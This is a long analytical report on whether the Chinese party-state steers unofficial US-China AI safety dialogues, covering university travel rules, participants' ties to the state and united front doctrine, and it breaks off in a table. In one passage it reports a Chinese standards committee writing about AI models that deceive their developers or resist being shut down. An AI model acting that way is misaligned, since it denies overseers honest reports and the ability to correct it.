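# State steering of unofficial AI safety dialogues and the question of united front influence

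## Unofficial AI safety dialogues and what steering means

Since about 2019, scientists and policy experts from China and Western countries have met outside government to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. They worry that AI systems could escape human control, and that attackers could use AI to make biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. Officially, the participants speak for themselves. Some dialogues end in a joint statement that participants take to ministers and company heads, while others publish very little.

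Some Western observers suspect that participants with ties to the Chinese state use the dialogues to promote Beijing's positions. The positions they mention most often are the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 statement of principles for governing AI worldwide, and China's opposition to US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A few observers go further and call this united front work, the Chinese Communist Party's practice of winning over, organising and using people and groups outside the Party. Critics on the Chinese side claim that Western talk of AI safety is itself a tool for holding China back. Both sides are accusing a government of acting through people who claim not to be acting for it. Whether such influence is improper or a normal part of these meetings depends largely on their purpose.

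### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means meetings of people who do not represent their governments, typically academics, think-tank staff and retired officials. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity, so nothing they say commits their ministries.

In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman explain why a government would let outsiders discuss its security policy with a rival. Both worked in the US government and now take part in a Track II, or unofficial, dialogue with Chinese counterparts. Edelman said Track II gives people a place to explore where two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" if an idea goes badly, because nobody in office proposed it. He compared this to a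 UN group of government experts on cybersecurity in which he took part for years, where the experts worked out common understandings that governments were free to adopt or ignore. He added that officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study on every element of a problem, whereas outsiders do and may suggest more creative directions.

Both men have a stake in the format, and one was interviewing the other on their own institution's podcast, so their view of its value should carry somewhat less weight. Their account of how it works is less self-serving, since they effectively admit that governments can ignore them. Hass also said he had met scepticism about Track II both inside government and after he left.

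Deniability also lets a government put forward its own ideas unofficially. It can float a position through a professor or a retired ambassador, see how the other side reacts, and say afterwards that the speaker was giving a personal opinion.

### The main dialogues

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, the small organisation that runs the series. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

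That first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The second was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and its signatories included the chairman, the director and the founding chairman of BAAI, a Beijing research institute. The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute hosted the third in Venice in September 2024. The fourth was in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the forum's partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The founders met in London in 2026 for the fifth. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-hosts. Each meeting has produced a joint statement about the risks of advanced AI and what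 governments and developers should do about them.

Participants in these dialogues also meet government officials. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and by IDAIS's own account the officials were enthusiastic about the statement. The scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai session. In Venice a group of policymakers joined them, along with Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. IDAIS also lists among the Venice signatories an assistant chief executive of the Singapore government agency that regulates media and digital industries, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Track II. The organisers advertise access to officials as a reason for holding the meetings.

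Hass and Edelman take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have held for seven years. It is narrower than IDAIS and closer to traditional arms-control diplomacy. Participants discuss how AI could set off a conflict that neither government wants, and how terrorists or criminals might use it for biological or cyber attacks. Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, described the work at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026. Edelman said it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Hass called the progress "jagged", with rounds that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden gain. This makes it difficult to judge the dialogue, or anyone's influence on it, from a single session.

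The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, also convenes US-Chinese meetings on AI. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice.

### The official talks

The importance of unofficial meetings, or at least their role, depends on whether governments are talking to each other. For a long time, the US and Chinese governments barely talked about AI. The Biden administration held one official round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called the attempt "shambolic" because the two sides had not done the groundwork and arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

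Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the talks were expected that month and would be the first on AI under Trump. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials from the two countries discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, treats the September talks as the first round of the new dialogue and names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as its leaders.

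The two governments gave the summit's agreement different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the White House announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term that Trump prefers to "AI", and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange by November, while the State Council promised it in November. Both described a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed on Trump's term, which the Chinese text does not use.

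The mismatch is trivial in itself, but it shows that when two governments disagree about a word, each can publish its own version. Unofficial groups give up that freedom when their scientists sign a single joint statement, so whoever gets a phrase into the draft has it endorsed by everyone who signs.

The September agreement left much open. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other. Unofficial experts are well suited to working on such gaps, and Chinese commentators appear to agree. After the September round, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account with links to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It claimed to have spoken with a core participant in the US-Chinese Track II dialogues and with someone connected to the Chinese negotiators. Its list of likely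 topics began with a shared definition of "major risk" and rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and ended with a wider framework in which more countries would have a say. The article shows how close the unofficial dialogues are to the official talks, but it does not link any topic to either source, so it does not prove that a Track II participant was carrying Beijing's agenda.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 28 September that Beijing was willing to talk to Washington through the government dialogue "and other channels". In the same remarks, reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

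Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, as cooperation on safety advanced, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected.

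Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The accounts that the two sides published afterwards diverge again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese version, in which Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

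The next official round was due on 27 November, according to UDN, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes a new quarrel between Washington and Beijing in early December over a US warning to companies about new Chinese regulations.

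The official channel is open but limited, and most of its terms have no agreed meaning yet, so both governments have a reason to care what unofficial experts propose. A definition of "serious incident" that a group of eminent scientists has already endorsed would be convenient to bring to official talks.

### Steering and co-optation

Steering here means a deliberate effort by a state, through participants, to move a dialogue's agenda, membership or wording towards the state's official position. Co-optation is an outcome in which the dialogue's output or prestige serves a state's policy in a way the other participants did not intend.

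Steering and co-optation can each happen without the other. If a participant pushes for a sentence on a ministry's orders and the rest of the group strikes it out, that is steering without co-optation. Co-optation without steering occurs if nobody pushes for anything, the scientists sign a statement in good faith, and a year later the same ministry quotes it as proof that the world's experts back its policy. Looking for an agent among the participants would not reveal this. Both definitions apply to any government. An American official who tells a professor before a trip to Shanghai which topics to avoid is also steering.

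Steering is hard to recognise because different things can look the same from outside. Suppose four people at four different dialogues each say that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, a position that matches Beijing's stated policy.

A computer scientist from Chengdu has argued for years, since well before her government took up the idea, that poorer countries will suffer from AI accidents and should have a vote on the rules. She believes this herself, and her view happens to match policy.

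A law professor from Beijing favours a role for the UN, but thinks that the United States and China must first agree on testing rules and that those rules should cover China's own military laboratories. At the dialogue he mentions only the UN role. Nobody told him to leave out the rest, but he knows what he can say abroad without getting into trouble at home.

Another participant, a retired ambassador, is carrying a message on instruction. Before she flew out, the foreign ministry asked her to tell the Americans that Beijing would accept a bilateral incident channel if both sides described it as supporting the UN process. She says so on the second morning, and everyone at the table understands where the message comes from.

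The last speaker introduces himself as an independent consultant. He proposes the sentence for the final statement and mentions that a private foundation would pay for the next three meetings. This is covert influence, because the other participants do not know that a government agency funds the foundation and wrote the sentence.

The scientist from Chengdu is not steering the dialogue, although her government may well benefit from what she says. The law professor is a harder case. He is sincere in everything he says, but what he leaves out distorts the discussion. If the rules that keep him silent were made for other reasons, the state has distorted the dialogue unintentionally. If officials chose him for the trip because they knew he would stay silent, they were steering, and he may not know it. The consultant is plainly steering, and he is also deceiving people who would have judged his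 proposal differently had they known who paid for it.

Outsiders misjudge the ambassador's case most often. She may be steering, if her purpose is to change what the group discusses or writes. But carrying official messages is also a large part of what Track II is for. Governments want to learn what the other side might accept before anyone has to commit to it, and a participant with no contact with her own ministry cannot tell them. Edelman's examples of what he has learned through his dialogue include that the combination of AI and biology worries his Chinese interlocutors, and that people in Beijing think the technology is moving faster than government can follow. Such remarks are valuable largely because they reveal official thinking. If hosts removed everyone with official connections, a Track II meeting would be less exposed to state influence, but governments would have much less reason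 to read its conclusions.

She differs from the consultant in whether the others know, or could reasonably guess, on whose behalf she speaks. A cleared participant, someone who attends unofficially but whose attendance or message a government has approved, could be any of the four, so approval alone does not settle which. For example, the scientist from Chengdu may have needed permission to travel, but she still says what she believes.

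The questions about the actual dialogues are which of the four the evidence shows, how often, and with what effect. Each of the four needs its own kind of evidence. For instance, publications that predate the policy point to a sincere view, while covert influence usually comes to light through money or documents, if at all. One proven case among five IDAIS meetings and seven years of Brookings-Tsinghua sessions would show that steering is possible, but not that it is common. Effect has to be judged separately, because the group may listen to an instructed message and drop it, while a sincere argument from a respected scientist may persuade the whole group to adopt a position that Beijing already holds.

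## How the Chinese party-state shapes its unofficial participants

Chinese professors who attend AI safety dialogues in cities such as Venice or London usually work for public universities and need their university's approval to travel. Most Chinese academics at meetings abroad have therefore been cleared to attend, whatever they say there. The university's control over them starts before any invitation and lasts until some weeks after they return.

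### Party committees

The Party's 2021 regulation on its university organisations requires a president to run the university under the leadership of its Party committee, which decides every major question collectively. The Party also controls the university's direction, officials, talent and ideology. Presidents are generally Party officials themselves (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so research priorities tend to stay in line with national ones.

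The Party has similar rules for state research institutes. According to China Daily's *CPC releases rules on managing public institution leadership* (2022), those who choose the heads of public institutions must put integrity ahead of ability. In Party usage, integrity includes political loyalty.

University Party committees also oversee foreign travel. The 2017 travel rules at China University of Petroleum in Beijing give the Party secretary chief responsibility for foreign affairs work. In March 2025, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology issued rules that put staff trips abroad under its Party committee's unified leadership.

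### Approval to travel

Universities base much of their practice on a central guideline from 2016. According to Wuhan University's 2019 travel rules, six bodies drew it up: the Party's Organisation Department (which manages officials' careers) and foreign affairs office, and the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and finance. The rules do not name the United Front Work Department among them.

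The guideline partly relaxed the rules on academic travel. Beijing tightly limits official travel, partly to stop officials from touring at public expense, and the drafters wanted universities to treat academic exchange separately. At the University of Science and Technology of China, for example, an administrative delegation may have at most six members and spend up to five days in one country, while researchers may stay as long as their work requires.

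That university is in Hefei and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body. Under its 2021 rules, departments submit their travel plans a year ahead, including any regular bilateral or multilateral consultations. A researcher needs an invitation that gives their name, the task, the dates and who will pay. The invitation may not come from a Chinese embassy, from a foreign mission in China or through an agency. The university posts the itinerary, invitation and funding source on its internal site for at least five working days. The department's leaders check the researcher's "ideological quality" and professional ability, the department's Party organisation signs a form, and the university's international office reviews the application.

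If the subject or the country is sensitive, or if the inviter has a "complicated background", the university has to ask the Academy. The rules don't list sensitive subjects or countries, so someone at the university in Hefei has to judge whether a dialogue with Americans about AI and nuclear weapons is sensitive.

Several of the best-known Chinese participants work at Tsinghua University. Under its procedure for staff trips abroad of under 90 days, *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*, applicants explain why the trip is necessary and list their family members, with each person's political affiliation, employer and any foreign citizenship or residence rights. The department approves the trip, the international office reviews it twice, and the traveller then attends a safety briefing.

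An official could use this system to steer a dialogue by approving a cautious speaker and delaying an outspoken one, but the rules are not evidence that anyone has done this to an AI dialogue. They also apply only to trips abroad, and two of the five IDAIS meetings took place in China.

Newer controls apply specifically to AI specialists. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers would give away confidential information, or that a foreign government might detain executives as bargaining chips. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that some AI staff at private companies such as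 Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. Prominent university researchers had faced such restrictions for years, but officials were now choosing people in private firms, based on their importance to the country rather than their rank.

By September the approval requirement covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). That month China also introduced exit bans for people the authorities consider a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The exit bans are public law, but the reports about company staff and their families come from unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

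According to all these accounts, the newer curbs are meant to keep technology in China, not to spread a message about AI governance. They could still change the dialogues, because the engineers who build China's most advanced models may be the least able to attend, which would leave more of the talking to professors and retired officials.

### Conduct abroad and reports afterwards

The rules on what travellers may say to foreigners are short and broad. Nankai University's 2016 rules allow staff to travel only if they support the Party's line and policies, and require them to protect the nation's honour, security and interests in their dealings abroad. Travellers from the University of Science and Technology of China must not harm national dignity or the university's reputation, or reveal state secrets. East China Normal University tells its academics that foreign exchange should serve national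 development and raise the university's soft power.

None of these clauses requires a traveller to defend a particular position, on AI or anything else. A professor could comply with all of them and still argue with a Chinese official on a panel. But "national interests" has no fixed meaning, and someone else decides afterwards whether the traveller has harmed them, so the natural response is to avoid subjects that might be judged harmful. A ministry that wants a particular message delivered has to arrange that separately, probably in a conversation that leaves no public trace.

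Participants have reporting duties after a trip. Staff at Tsinghua hand back their official passports within seven days and submit a summary of the trip to their department within a month. Those with access to state secrets sign a secrecy pledge before they leave and complete another record when they return. Fuzhou University's *A.中国大陆籍人员回国提醒（系统填报出国团组）*, a reminder to returning staff, requires scans of passport stamps and boarding passes within three days, followed by a report on results, a form on follow-up, and both the approved and actual itineraries. The duty seems to be more personal for company executives. Kyabram Free Press' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel* repeats the Journal's report that executives who travel must brief the authorities afterwards on what they did and whom they met.

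Much of this is ordinary bureaucracy, and most items on the Fuzhou list would be more useful to an auditor than to an intelligence officer. Still, foreign participants should assume that some account of the meeting will reach a Chinese office. Western participants also pass on what they learn, but they can mostly choose what to include.

Some details that look sinister have ordinary explanations. The University of Science and Technology of China requires anyone over 70 to travel with a companion and to have a health certificate and a letter from their family or employer. A silent younger colleague beside an elderly scientist might be a minder, or might be there because of the scientist's age.

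The university refuses travel applications for six months from staff who fail to publish the required details. It does not reimburse people who change their itinerary without permission, and it reports serious breaches to the person's department and to its discipline office. The Hefei rules also make whoever sends a traveller responsible for that traveller, so a head of department has little to gain from approving a risky trip and must explain it if it goes badly.

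The rules do not show how often universities punish anyone. Uncooperative academics are probably hurt more by losing benefits that cooperative ones can expect, such as promotion, a seat on an advisory committee and further invitations. For an expert who hopes to influence Chinese policy, losing the committee seat might hurt more than any formal penalty.

### How close participants are to the state

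Academic computer scientists are usually the participants furthest from the state, but they can still have official ties. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene IDAIS, built their reputations on research and business, and neither speaks for a ministry. Yet Yao runs Tsinghua's College of AI and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, also sits on a national AI governance committee and directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute.

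BAAI in Beijing and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are state-backed bodies that do technical work, including safety tests, but their leaders depend on government support in a way that a tenured professor does not. Americans may also have legal reasons to be wary of BAAI, because the US government has put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

Former officials are even closer to the party-state, at least in what they know. Fu Ying was a vice minister of foreign affairs and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue. She no longer speaks for the ministry, but foreigners listen to her partly because they think she understands its views. Her Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan has never been a diplomat, but he advises the State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Asia Society's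 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes the Foreign Ministry as heavily dependent on outside experts, and names the Tsinghua institute that Xue founded and where Fu is honorary dean.

Among unofficial participants, think tanks inside the state are the closest to it. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) sits under the industry ministry, provides services to the government and does some work for the military industry. Analysts outside China widely describe the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, introduces CICIR as one of the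 country's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks and does not mention the ministry. If the outside description is right, anyone who talks to a CICIR researcher should expect an intelligence service to have access to the notes. That would be collecting information rather than steering a dialogue, though the same person could do both.

Closeness to the state is a poor guide to what people argue. The newsletter summarises essays that Chinese experts published around the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, and the one nearest to Beijing's official positions came from a university. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote that China would not accept being drawn into rules that Washington had defined alone, that AI security should not become an excuse for treating civilian AI and scientific exchange as security matters, and that the Global South must have a say. CICIR's essay argued that only China and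 the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance of AI, which fits awkwardly with Beijing's insistence on the UN as the main channel. It also relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, for its account of the risks.

CICIR may have been writing for a different audience. But a host who tried to filter out official positions that month by trusting the professor and discounting the think tank would have done roughly the opposite.

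### Influence in the other direction

People in these dialogues also bring ideas into China. The best-documented case is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which its founders present as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

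By their account, a few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body under the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. But the authorities were mainly concerned with politically sensitive content at the time, and the 2023 regulation on generative AI mostly dealt with that.

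In 2023 Chinese scientists began to sign international statements, including a one-sentence warning about extinction in May and the first IDAIS statement in October. China then attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, where the British and American governments announced their safety institutes. The worried scientists could now ask for a similar institute at home. At a BAAI conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark mentioned a Chinese institute. A month later the Party's leaders promised a system for supervising AI safety, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to position themselves as the national institute.

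The outcome was CnAISDA, a compromise launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, so the government did not have to choose among them. The document its founders presented there begins with evaluation, research and setting standards, the functions Britain had given its own institute. It also proposes early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

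That is fairly strong evidence that scientists with foreign contacts changed something in China. It is weaker evidence that the dialogues did, since the Bletchley summit and the example of foreign institutes seem to have mattered at least as much as the Track II meetings. Ten jurisdictions had such an institute by the time of the Paris launch, and China might have wanted one even if no scientist had asked. Some interviewees may also have had a reason to exaggerate their own role.

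Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, did not test models, and had a website only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

Policy language has moved further since then. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official account warned of unprecedented risks and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, a Berkeley institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, collects later statements. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must prevent loss of control, and repeated much of the Politburo's list. In September China's main committee for cybersecurity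 and AI standards wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and about models that deceive their developers or resist being shut down.

Chinese officials have evidently absorbed the worries that IDAIS participants have raised since 2023, but it is much harder to establish that they did so because of IDAIS. By 2026 any official could have read about deceptive models in AI companies' own reports, and the standards committee drew on industry reports. The Chinese word for safety, anquan, also means security, so a promise to supervise AI anquan can cover anything from escaped AI systems to forbidden political speech. When the Party explained its 2024 promise to do so, it mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

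The closest thing to a change in behaviour was a set of pledges by seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The pledges came from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry, after developers from several countries had made similar commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen China's safety advocates turn their international standing into strict testing of Chinese models.

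### One person, two roles

The careers of the leading Chinese participants do not fit a division between envoys, who carry the state's message abroad, and policy entrepreneurs, who bring foreign ideas into China.

Fu Ying is the clearest example. In Paris she announced that CnAISDA, an institution the safety-minded scientists had wanted for over a year, was China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes. In a newspaper article that week, she called on the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry, and she defended open-source AI models against Bengio's warnings. Her defense of open source suited national industry, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers of such models, but many engineers outside China also agree with it. She was representing her country on the trip while also taking a side in a real technical dispute.

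A scientist's roles at home and abroad depend on each other. A scientist who wants to change Chinese policy needs access to officials, and keeps it partly by not embarrassing them abroad. Contact with foreigners makes the scientist more useful at home, because ministries without technical staff need someone who knows what the British and Americans are doing. In return, the state gets representatives whom foreign scientists already respect. CnAISDA's Paris document reflects the interests of both the scientists and the state, with its passage on existential risk a few lines below a proposal that the United Nations be the central platform for governing AI.

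Agreement with official policy proves little about whether the state shaped the views of someone like Xue Lan. His committee issued norms on human control in 2021, two years before the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the state may have followed him on this point.

Statements to a Chinese audience are better evidence. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, with senior Chinese figures in attendance, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said this at home while Beijing was promoting AI as a source of growth, so he probably does not voice his fears only to foreigners. The conference also attracts foreign guests, however, so his remarks are weaker evidence than a private conversation among Chinese colleagues would be.

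### Experts without authority

Even a persuasive expert may reach only part of the government. An Asia Society briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who understand advanced AI models are not the people with the power to regulate them. In Washington, the Commerce Department centre that tests models cannot stop a company from releasing one. In Beijing, Yao, Zeng and their colleagues have no authority to negotiate. The Foreign Ministry does negotiate, but it cannot direct the security agencies, the economic planners or the military.

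The most powerful officials rarely meet foreign AI experts. These officials include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the Party commissions for national security and cyberspace, and Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. A participant who carries a message from the Foreign Ministry is therefore conveying the view of a single ministry, which has fairly little influence over AI policy. Other parts of the state may not share that view, or may not have formed one yet.

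Foreigners may mistake a Chinese researcher's own view for state steering. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess the safety of an AI system without access to it, and many Western safety researchers would agree. Asia Society notes that in Washington this argument can easily sound like a demand for sensitive American technology. A ministry might welcome that access, but a researcher who asks for it at a dialogue could be making an ordinary professional point without knowing what any ministry wants.

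## United front work and foreign scientific exchange

People use the label "united front work" for a Communist doctrine about alliances, for the Party bodies that put the doctrine into practice, and sometimes for any Chinese attempt to influence foreigners. The Party publishes a good deal about the doctrine and the bodies. Researchers have documented the covert use of scientists and think tanks in relatively few cases and have only inferred it in many others.

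### Alliances against a common enemy

The united front doctrine began with Lenin, who argued that revolutionaries should ally temporarily with friends and lesser enemies to defeat a greater one. In the 1920s the Chinese Communists joined the Nationalists, a much larger party, against the warlords who had divided the country. The Nationalists turned on them in 1927 and killed thousands. After Japan's full-scale invasion in 1937 the two parties allied again, uneasily, and once Japan had lost they fought a civil war. In a 2024 article for *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, Xi Jinping counted five united fronts, from the alliance of the 1920s to today's "patriotic united front".

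The doctrine's best-known phrase comes from Mao Zedong, who in October 1939 named the united front, armed struggle and Party building as the three "magic weapons" with which the Party would defeat its enemies. The United Front Work Department and a committee that Mao headed date from about the same time, according to the Department's own history as relayed by Sinopsis (2019), a Czech research project on China. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who works from Chinese-language sources, told a US congressional commission that Mao was writing about the alliance strategy in general, though writers often assume he meant the Department (Joske, 2023, in *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*). Later leaders kept the phrase. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, told the US Senate in 2025 that Mao's framing was still the Party's core understanding of the work (Mattis, in *PRC Malign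 influence at Home and Abroad*).

In an essay of March 1940, Mao wrote that the Party should strengthen the progressives, win over the people in the middle and isolate the "die-hards". He thought the people in the middle, who included businessmen, the more open-minded gentry and regional commanders, could decide who won. They did not have to become Communists, but he expected them to come over only if the Party was strong, respected their interests and kept beating the die-hards.

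Their position could also change once the Party no longer needed them. Gerry Groot, an Australian political scientist, argued in his book *Managing Transitions* (2004) that the Party relies on united front work most heavily when it needs outside help to get through a period of change. In a podcast summarised by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, he recalled the private business owners of the 1950s. The Party tolerated them for several years, then took over their firms in 1956, when Mao declared that China had achieved socialism.

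In Mao's scheme, a foreign computer scientist who fears advanced AI and has no strong opinion of the Party belongs to the middle group. An official doing united front work would not have to change the scientist's politics, and the fear could be reasonable. It would be enough if the scientist concluded that Beijing takes the danger more seriously than Washington does and said so in public. This is an inference from the doctrine about what the Party might find useful, not evidence that anyone has tried it at a dialogue.

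### The current regulations

The Party issued its first general regulation on united front work, a trial version, in 2015 (Xinhua, *China publishes regulation on CPC's united front work*, 2015). The current regulations, issued in December 2020, have 61 articles. Article 2 defines the united front as an alliance, led by the Party, of workers, "builders" of socialism, and patriots who support socialism, reunification with Taiwan or national rejuvenation.

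Article 5 lists twelve groups that united front work should reach, including members of the small legal parties that accept Communist leadership, intellectuals outside the Party, ethnic minorities, religious figures, private business people, current and returned overseas students, people in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and overseas Chinese. Foreigners with no Chinese background are not on the list, unless they fit its last item, which covers anyone else with whom the Party needs contact and unity. Article 37, on work overseas, comes closest to including them. Most of it concerns the loyalty of Chinese people abroad and opposition to Taiwanese independence, but it also directs officials to promote friendship between China and other countries and to create a favourable international environment.

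Analysts have read the revision in different ways. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, presented it in the title of its *Political Warfare Alert* (2021) as an expansion of the Party's foreign influence mission. Mai's South China Morning Post report, *China's Communist Party targets Chinese abroad to rally support*, described it as an effort to rally Chinese citizens abroad. The second reading is closer to the text, although the clause on the international environment is broad enough to justify almost any friendly contact with foreigners.

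Under the Party's own rules, a Chinese scientist at an AI dialogue may be a central target of united front work, while a Western scientist is a marginal one. The work is aimed at people outside the Party, especially prominent "representative figures", and Article 17 gives priority to academics with senior titles, leading researchers and heads of university departments. Their employer's Party committee must give them ideological guidance, support them in their work and involve them in united front activities. Under Article 48, officials track prominent figures' views and political behaviour, particularly their position on major questions of principle. A Party member at the dialogue is not a target and could only be one of the people doing the work.

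Article 10 requires every university and research institute to make an office responsible for united front work. In 2021 Northwest A&F University, an agricultural university in Shaanxi province, sent instructions on the new regulations to all its Party committees and to the members of its united front leading group. Tsinghua University's Party committee spoke at the Party's central conference on united front work in 2015. A collection of conference materials lists its speech under a title about universities as bases for training representative figures from outside the Party.

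Tsinghua's Party committee has united front duties towards all professors there who are not Party members, including those who take part in IDAIS or the Brookings dialogue. But the regulations apply equally to professors in unrelated fields who have no foreign contacts, and they do not show whether anyone has used them to influence what a Tsinghua scientist says about AI.

### The Department and its neighbours

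The United Front Work Department reports to the Party's Central Committee and has counterparts in Party committees down to the local level. Most Chinese embassies and consulates also include some of its personnel, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's United Front Work* (2026), which reissues part of the Commission's 2023 report to Congress. The Department says little about its own structure. Joske learned of its twelfth bureau from a passing reference in the Global Times to one of the bureau's officials (*Reorganizing the United Front Work Department*, China Brief, 2019).

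In March 2018 the Party put ethnic affairs, religion and relations with overseas Chinese under the United Front Work Department. The Department absorbed the state offices for religion and overseas Chinese, while the State Ethnic Affairs Commission kept its name but came under the Department's leadership. Groot (2018) argues in *The Rise and Rise of the United Front Work Department under Xi* that this ended much of the pretence that these institutions were separate from the Party. Joske ranked the restructuring among the largest in any core civilian Party department since the early 1950s. The science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences remained outside the Department. Absorbing the overseas Chinese office probably mattered most for scientific exchange, because that office had contacts among Chinese professionals abroad.

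A leading group set up in 2015 coordinates the wider united front effort. At least 26 Party and state bodies took part in its activities in 2017, but it is unclear how the coordination works in practice, according to *What should Australia do about…*, a policy brief from the Australian think tank China Matters. The bodies that foreigners most often confuse with the United Front Work Department have their own superiors and usual contacts abroad.

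| Body | Where it belongs | Usual contacts abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Front Work Department | Party Central Committee | Overseas Chinese, students, ethnic and religious communities |
| International Department | Party Central Committee | More than 600 foreign political parties |
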